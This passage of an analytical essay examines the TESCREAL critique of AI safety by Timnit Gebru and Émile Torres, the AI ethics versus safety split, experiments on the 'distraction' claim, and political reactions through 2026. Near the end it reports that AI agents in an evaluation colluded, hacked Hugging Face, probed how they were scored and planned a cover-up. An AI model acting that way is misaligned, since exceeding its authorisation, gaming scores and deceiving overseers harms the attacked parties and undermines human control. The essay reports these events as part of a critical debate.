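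Such models were central to Google's business, and the company and Gebru disagreed over whether the paper should be published. On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Google's leaders said she had resigned. Two weeks later, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition denouncing her dismissal (MIT Technology Review, 2020). On the first anniversary of her departure, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI independently of the big technology companies. Its initial budget was $3.7 million, all from foundations, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021).

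### The money behind "AI safety"

In November 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed, Gebru published an essay in *Wired* titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". She argued that billionaires close to EA had spent heavily in the name of protecting humanity from AI, and that their money had shaped the field in ways that harm marginalised people.

Gebru told more of the story in a 2023 conversation with Torres, which Truthdig published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* More than ten years earlier, someone had told her about an EA conference where Peter Thiel said that anyone who wanted to save the world should work on AI. This person defended the advice with the kind of calculation Srinivasan attacked, in which even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, but the people who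 believed it were on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them.

Gebru sees a cycle in the history of AI companies, in which the same people warn of an apocalypse and then build the technology they warned about. Musk and Thiel invested in DeepMind, which was founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for system able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others set up OpenAI as a safer rival. Some of OpenAI's staff then decided that it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and he launched another AI company the same year.

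Srinivasan had complained in 2015 that EA's humanitarian logic led to more spending on computers. Gebru could point to three companies as examples. Their record is her best evidence because it holds whatever the founders' motives were, but it doesn't show that all spending on AI safety has this effect. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to kill everyone, founded an institute that took money from some of the same donors and has built no large models, though DeepMind's founders got to know Thiel through its annual conference.

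### Seven movements, one acronym

Gebru and Torres turned this history into a theory in *The TESCREAL bundle*, which the online journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. Earlier critics had objected to a moral theory and a style of philanthropy. Gebru and Torres ask why anyone is trying to build AGI in the first place, so they are offering an explanation of why much of the AI industry exists. They find it in seven overlapping movements, whose initials make up the acronym:

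- Transhumanism: the view that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- Extropianism: a libertarian form of transhumanism, organised from 1988, that wants intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit.
- Singularitarianism: the expectation that AI will begin to improve itself and soon leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism: the hope, in its modern form, that posthumans and digital minds will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
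- Rationalism: a community, formed around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, that tries to reason better and has long thought about AI.
- Effective altruism and longtermism, which supply the last three letters.

The acronym began as a convenience. Torres recalled that they could hardly mention Nick Bostrom without explaining that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, worked closely with the leading Cosmist Ben Goertzel, had ties to rationalism and EA, and had helped to found longtermism. His institute also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky has a similar history. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, adds that billionaires including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have together given tens of billions of dollars to the movements and their projects. The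 movements also share a vision of the future in which AGI brings either paradise or doom.

The people and the money behind the seven movements do overlap, much as Gebru and Torres say, but the beliefs overlap less. Torres calls singularitarianism a version of transhumanism and Cosmism "transhumanism on steroids", and Extropianism was a transhumanist movement from the start, so the first four letters stand for one belief held with varying degrees of ambition. Gebru herself said in the *Truthdig* conversation that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists need not be transhumanists. She thinks all seven share the urge to maximise something, but that is a weak link, since an effective altruist who pays for bed nets may have no opinion about digital minds.

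### The descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to the Anglo-American eugenics of the early twentieth century. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and tried to prevent others from having any. A second wave arose once genetic engineering made it possible, at least in theory, to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 and hoped humanity would "transcend itself". Goertzel, who co-authored the first book on AGI, wanted to create a "transhuman AGI". Gebru had expected a loose connection between eugenics and AGI and was surprised to find such a direct one.

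Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survive. Globaia's digest of the paper lists some of their evidence. In 1996 leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list; Bostrom wrote one such message, for which he apologised in 2023. His 2002 paper on existential risk includes "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than others. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system for people that deducted points for an IQ of 100. It gave low scores to people working on poverty or the climate and the highest to people working on AI.

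This evidence is damaging, and measuring people's IQ is no reason to trust an organisation's judgment of them more. But the evidence can't show whether an advanced AI would escape human control. *Views on AI aren't binary*, a 2023 survey of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, reports that some critics think the bundle's influence undermines both the moral and the "intellectual legitimacy" of work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The moral charge may be fair to some of the people involved, but the intellectual charge depends on confusing where an idea came from with whether it is true. Galton, for example, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers still use to measure racial bias in software.

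We can still use an idea's origins to decide where to look for mistakes. A community that ranks people on a single scale of intelligence may too easily imagine a machine at the top of it. Some arguments for AI risk depend on such a scale, but Ord's argument about a system that resists being switched off requires only that the system be good at getting what it seeks.

Transhumanism has also led people to very different politics. In 2023, James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to Gebru and Torres from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They compare the idea of a toxic bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley elite to a conspiracy theory, and call the label "an excuse for lazy scholarship and bad arguments" because it treats a complicated set of groups as one. They want the left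 to correct the flaws of these philosophies and develop its own hopeful vision of technology. They argued against the acronym again on the podcast Bungacast in 2025.

Gebru and Torres rely largely on what the people they criticize published and whom they funded, and they accept that many people working on AGI don't know how close they are to the seven movements, so "conspiracy" is the wrong word for their argument. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that the movements' shared origins prove little. A former editor of the transhumanist magazine *h+* told Torres, in an interview for Mindplex, that transhumanists around 2007–2010 mostly talked about living longer, and that sacrificing almost everybody for imaginary future people was not a common idea. Torres agreed. If so, the part of the TESCREAL bundle that Torres finds most dangerous came later, from longtermism, and has little to do with Huxley.

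### Boosters and doomers

Many people in these movements want AGI delayed or banned, which complicates the theory that the movements drive the race to build it. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) answers that AI's boosters and its "doomers" have common origins. Both imagine a future of digital minds, space colonies and endless life, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone before then. Torres also notes that the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the loudest boosters, for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

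Brennan accepts part of the TESCREAL argument in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 essay in *Asterisk*. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find remarkably alike because both believe in elections and free speech. The acronym helps outsiders recognize the shared assumptions they need to know to follow the debate. But Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them.

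The comparison with the two parties also shows the limits of Torres's defence. A belief in elections explains why Americans vote but not why one party wins. Likewise, shared dreams of the future cannot explain why some people build AGI while others with the same dreams try to stop them. Gebru and Torres have a better answer in the cycle Gebru described, in which fear of someone else's AGI becomes a reason to build one's own. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, takes up this point, arguing that the prospect of apocalypse spurs members of the bundle to build AGI first. This fits the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic well but doesn't fit Yudkowsky.

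It also does not explain why the race became so expensive. Google bought DeepMind and Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and neither company needed a theory of the posthuman future to see that AI might be profitable. The language models Gebru criticised in 2020 were part of research that mattered to Google's ordinary business. Gebru herself tells listeners that the dangers of AI come from old ideas such as centralising power and maximising profit. Most plausibly, the bundle explains why a few small laboratories set out to build AGI when most researchers were laughing at the idea, and commercial motives explain most of what followed.

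Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, are a further difficulty for the TESCREAL argument. Both came to fear superintelligence, although Gebru says neither belonged to the bundle and Torres recalls that longtermists once struggled to interest them in the subject. Gebru suggests that scientists may want to feel important, and calls the belief a secular religion. That is possible, but one could say the same of almost anyone who changes their mind about a major question, and it doesn't address the two men's reasons.

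Brennan believes the real disagreement is about whether AI might kill everyone soon. Someone who thinks this could happen within 30 years will worry about AI, whatever they believe about future generations, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate. Few of the people Gebru and Torres criticise are acting on a one-in-a-billion chance, since most expect powerful AI soon. Brennan also thinks Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on the dreadful things that longtermist arguments might permit.

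Brennan is less fair about what Torres wants instead. Torres has written that we should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan answers that for most of history only half of all children reached 15, whereas 96% do today. This is a powerful reply to that sentence, but it doesn't address the 2024 paper, in which Gebru and Torres call for a different kind of AI and don't ask anyone to give up medicine.

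### A tool for everything

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the seven movements. Engineers normally start by specifying what a tool is for, who will use it and in what conditions. They can then decide which tests it must pass and tell buyers what not to do with it. A system meant to do everything has no such specification, so "one cannot design appropriate tests" to establish its proper uses. Gebru and Torres apply this argument to today's language models as well as to AGI, because companies offer those models for almost any task.

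They add that building ever larger systems makes matters worse, because it consumes resources and requires so much data that developers cannot properly document it. Companies that talk about their systems as if they were people, or present themselves as guardians against extinction, also find it easier to escape blame for ordinary harms. Gebru's example is the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of the work. She wants companies to prove that they obtained their data with consent, and thinks existing regulators could enforce much of this.

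Her 2018 study illustrates the engineering argument well. Facial recognition has a defined task, so she could count the errors and compare them between groups. The study also shows that a system with a defined task can still reach the market with faults that its makers failed to look for.

A defender of general systems can answer that nobody has to test them for everything. A hospital can check how well a language model summarises its own records, and a developer can check whether the model helps people make weapons. These tests are useful, but they reveal little about uses that nobody thought of. We trust people with open-ended jobs because of exams, supervision and the threat of being sued. But we also have long experience of how people fail, and a bad doctor can't be copied into thousands of hospitals overnight, as a model can.

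Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which cites them, also rejects AGI as the field's goal. Following their advice would mean giving up a general model's ability to do many small jobs for which nobody would build a separate tool. The advice also brings them unexpectedly close to Yudkowsky. Although he fears a system that pursues its own aims and they fear one that fails people in untested uses, he too thinks that nobody knows how to make AGI safe. Torres, as Brennan points out, also shares his support for a moratorium on AI research.

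## The critics and public views of AI safety, 2023–2026

The best-known call for a moratorium was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which Gebru attacked within days. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such things. It also called for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

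The first footnote cited the paper on language models over which Gebru had left Google. She and three of her co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March. In a statement quoted at length in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, and pointed out that they had made them in their own paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas. They saw the danger as coming from companies that exploit people and centralise power. The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. A passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces calls the institute "longtermist" and links it to a future of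 space colonies and trillions of digital people, in terms very close to Torres's.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing researchers implies their support only for the sentence that carries the citation. This was a poor defence, because the sentence was about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", which the four had called imaginary. The institute had a better answer to the charge that it ignored present harms. In its list of frequently asked questions, it acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and thanked the scholars who had exposed them. Both sides wanted stricter rules for AI companies, but they disagreed about whether the machines themselves could become dangerous.

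The critics' description of the letter reached the press that same week, when a photo caption in Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* described longtermists as thinking humans must do "whatever is necessary to achieve a techno-utopia". In May more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. *Nature* then ran an editorial against talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", one of the dismissive pieces discussed in *Big bang, low bar*. Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

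### Two groups of researchers

Researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, which studies the harm that AI systems already do, also mostly write papers with others in their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Roytburg and Miller name two disputes behind the split. One is over the distraction claim, that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms, for which they cite Gebru's *Wired* essay. The other is over the complaint that calls for "justice" are too vague for engineers to act on.

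The gap between the two fields is real but smaller than it looks from the headline figure. Just over half of these authors had used the vocabulary of both fields. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this reliance on a few people isn't specific to the divide. The main results combine all six years, so they can't be used to tell whether the quarrel of 2023 made researchers less likely to collaborate. People who study discrimination and people who study loss of control need different skills, and might work separately even if they got on well.

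In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total and were overtaken by safety papers, but their yearly number rose from 318 to 1,213. The critics did not stop AI safety from becoming an established field. The growth in ethics papers is mild evidence against the distraction claim, although ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety research.

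Silva and Oduro draw on Gebru and Torres, and some of their findings support Gebru's complaint about what safety researchers leave out. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and 8 of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race. They acknowledge that part of this difference follows from their definitions, which usually assign social bias to ethics. Their count also gives little support to equating safety research with talk of extinction. Only 28 of the safety papers are mainly about controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Nearly three quarters are about understanding how models work inside, attacking them to find their faults, or training them to behave.

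### Testing the distraction claim

The worry that misplaced fears about AI might waste effort is older than the dispute over the pause letter. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 article in *Nature*, and Robinson had already argued in 2022 that such fears were a distraction. The worry's popularity after 2023 is therefore poor evidence of Gebru's influence. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, also tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms.

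They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

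Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it by 0.18 points. One result in the second experiment favoured the distraction claim. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the larger third experiment, such readers rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Participants in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines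 they had read.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that discussing long-term risks makes ordinary readers worry less about present harms, which is the claim Robinson needed when he wrote about public attention. But the participants read a few headlines once and could rate every harm as serious, whereas foundations and senators have to choose how to use limited money and time. The University of Zurich quotes Hoes's suitably modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

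The evidence on institutions is mixed. According to *Whose Safety?*, the safety policies of leading AI companies set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most have none for discrimination; Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Gebru could fairly cite this, but it doesn't show that the companies would have set a threshold for discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. Governments have sometimes dealt with both kinds of risk. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, but most of the risk sessions at Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later were about catastrophes.

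Even campaigners focused on extinction may have a reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their description of the public was accurate enough in November 2025 but soon became outdated.

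### The alarm of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models where Mitchell had been chief ethics scientist at the time of the pause letter. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) quotes his charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

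Coxon's background drew commentators back to the movements the critics had written about. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* notes that he spent his formative years among London's rationalists. Its author finds EA, rationalism and longtermism absurd, at least in their popular forms, and is uneasy that so many people who fear AI come from that world, but refuses to conclude that AI is therefore fine. The TESCREAL argument tends to blur this distinction between the movements' faults and the dangers of AI. The essay is less reliable on what these people fear, since it dwells on extinction centuries or millions of years away, while Coxon was talking about the end of this decade. Its author had taken little interest in the movements until the alarm over AI made them hard to ignore, so the essay is better evidence of Coxon's influence than of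 Torres's.

*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal 2026), published the same day in Tech Policy Press, shows clearer influence. It credits Gebru and Torres with the TESCREAL acronym and urges policymakers to resist what Maréchal calls the cult of AI. Until 2025 she had thought the beliefs the acronym names were too outlandish to be worth her time. But she writes that only a small community of scholars and journalists has studied them, most political and media elites avoid the subject, and the acronym puts off some of her own colleagues.

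Torres is more optimistic. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (the Overton window is the range of ideas that people can discuss respectably), Torres (2026) cites home-made magazines in Seattle that explain the acronym, a *New York Times* profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that describes his ties to EA and rationalism, and an *Economist* article that called EA the century's biggest idea. The *Economist* article is weak evidence that EA's critics are succeeding, and Torres complains that its journalists failed to connect EA with the other TESCREAL ideologies. The *Times* could also report what Amodei read as a young man without accepting the TESCREAL theory of why AI companies exist.

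The Future of Life Institute now sounds more like its critics. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns against replacing people in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions". Gebru and her co-authors said in 2023 that AI companies were centralising power. But the institute's own pause letter had already objected to unelected tech leaders, so the institute may not have taken this concern from its critics.

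### Where Torres and Gebru stand

Torres (2026) goes further in *AI Safety, Explained*, arguing that the aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", are "broadly pro-extinctionist". Torres claims that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 to mean anything that would prevent a utopia of digital posthumans. In this argument, aligning a superintelligence means ensuring that it does not cause an existential catastrophe. An aligned superintelligence would therefore deliver the utopia, in which posthumans have replaced us.

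This fits some of the field's founders. Yudkowsky, for example, has written of a "glorious transhumanist future". But Bostrom's concept also covers the case in which a machine kills everyone, and someone can work to prevent that without wanting posthumans. Torres also uses "extinction" for the replacement of humanity by its successors, whereas most readers will think of mass death. One may object to both, as Torres does, but a researcher trying to prevent mass death isn't necessarily in favour of replacement. The words "as traditionally conceived" allow for such researchers, and the papers that Silva and Oduro counted suggest that they now do most of the published research.

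Torres remains concerned about AI. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Torres listed the "out-of-control AI race" among the urgent problems for the incoming Democrats. Torres was also founding an anti-TESCREAL institute that would try to influence new progressive members of Congress.

Gebru's position seems to have changed little. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms* (September 2026), a second-hand account, reports her argument that stories of extinction can distract from present harms and the people responsible for them. The break-in at Hugging Face tests this view because the agents did things nobody had told them to do, but it also gives her some support. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court agreed, it would be holding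 a company responsible for its product, as Gebru wants.

### The left turns towards the risk

Other writers on the left had by then decided the danger was real. Lovely, who had made the socialist case for longtermism in 2022, wrote *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the cover story of a Jacobin issue on AI. It opens with the Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who said "we should not resist succession". Torres could cite both men as people who would welcome our replacement, but Lovely uses them to show that a few very rich men may be deciding humanity's fate.

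Robinson interviewed Lovely after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made AI developers liable for damage if they ignored best practice on safety. In the interview, published in Current Affairs as *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Lovely responded to a suspicion common on the left, that executives talk about extinction only to advertise their products or put off regulation. He thought there was some truth in it. But Sam Altman had joked about AI ending the world before he founded OpenAI, and he spoke less about such dangers as he came closer to power and profit, when a salesman would have had more reason to talk about them.

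Lovely also gave an example of competition undermining good intentions. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had at the time to a team that was meant to work out, within four years, how to control superintelligence. About a year later the company disbanded the team, which had reportedly never received its full share.

Robinson told Lovely that since ChatGPT he better understood why someone would pay so much attention to the dangers of AI. He called them "quite real" and said there were few downsides to taking safety seriously. In 2022 he had thought the comparison with nuclear weapons weakened the case for AI risk, but now, when Lovely called an agreement between the United States and China utopian, Robinson brought up the arms control treaties of the Cold War. He said the issue was serious whatever one thought about the technology's limits, though he did not say he expected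 AI to escape human control. Still reasoning as a socialist, he argued that the state has to step in because companies that chase profit push their risks onto everyone else.

More of the left came to a similar view in 2026. Futrelle's article in *The Nation* tells readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. *If you don’t think AI can wipe out humanity* (Obeidallah, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of three AI companies in August: "Stop building machines that humans cannot control". The next month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. Also in September, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over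 the human future.

These people share the critics' distrust of technology billionaires, but that is weak evidence that they learned it from the critics. Sanders was attacking billionaires long before the term TESCREAL existed. It is clearer that they did not adopt the critics' view that fear of superintelligence is a longtermist idea, since none of them relies on trillions of future people to argue that superintelligence is dangerous.

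### Robinson's claims against events

Robinson's weakest argument in "Defective Altruism" was that we had little reason to worry about superintelligence while nobody could explain how to build it. AI developers went ahead without that explanation. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results aren't yet superintelligence, and Robinson never said that a computer couldn't do great mathematics. But the lack of a theory was a much smaller obstacle than he supposed.

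Robinson's comparison with pocket calculators has held up no better. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, and Futrelle reports that they also planned a cover-up. A system that breaks rules in pursuit of a score is close to the one in Ord's argument, which Robinson had dismissed as dystopian fiction. In that argument people also cannot stop the machines, which has not happened. The agents showed no superhuman intelligence and left tens of thousands of messages describing what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an informed impression, and nobody knows how hard the rest would be.

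Robinson did better on the harms he thought people were neglecting. He had worried about fake images, and Maréchal writes that Musk's AI products may be most famous for producing sexualised images of millions of people without their consent. He had said the outcome would depend on who holds power, and OpenAI's treatment of its own safety team is a fair example. His fear that ordinary people could make dangerous weapons has become one of the main concerns of AI safety, so it was never a good example of something safety researchers overlook. The effect on jobs is harder to judge. Lovely said in the interview that past predictions of mass automation had mostly not come true, but that it would be wrong to count on this forever.

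Robinson's claim that talk of extinction crowds out these other worries has the least support after Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. According to the summary of the September article in his own magazine, AI risks many kinds of catastrophe "whether or not it will bring about our extinction".
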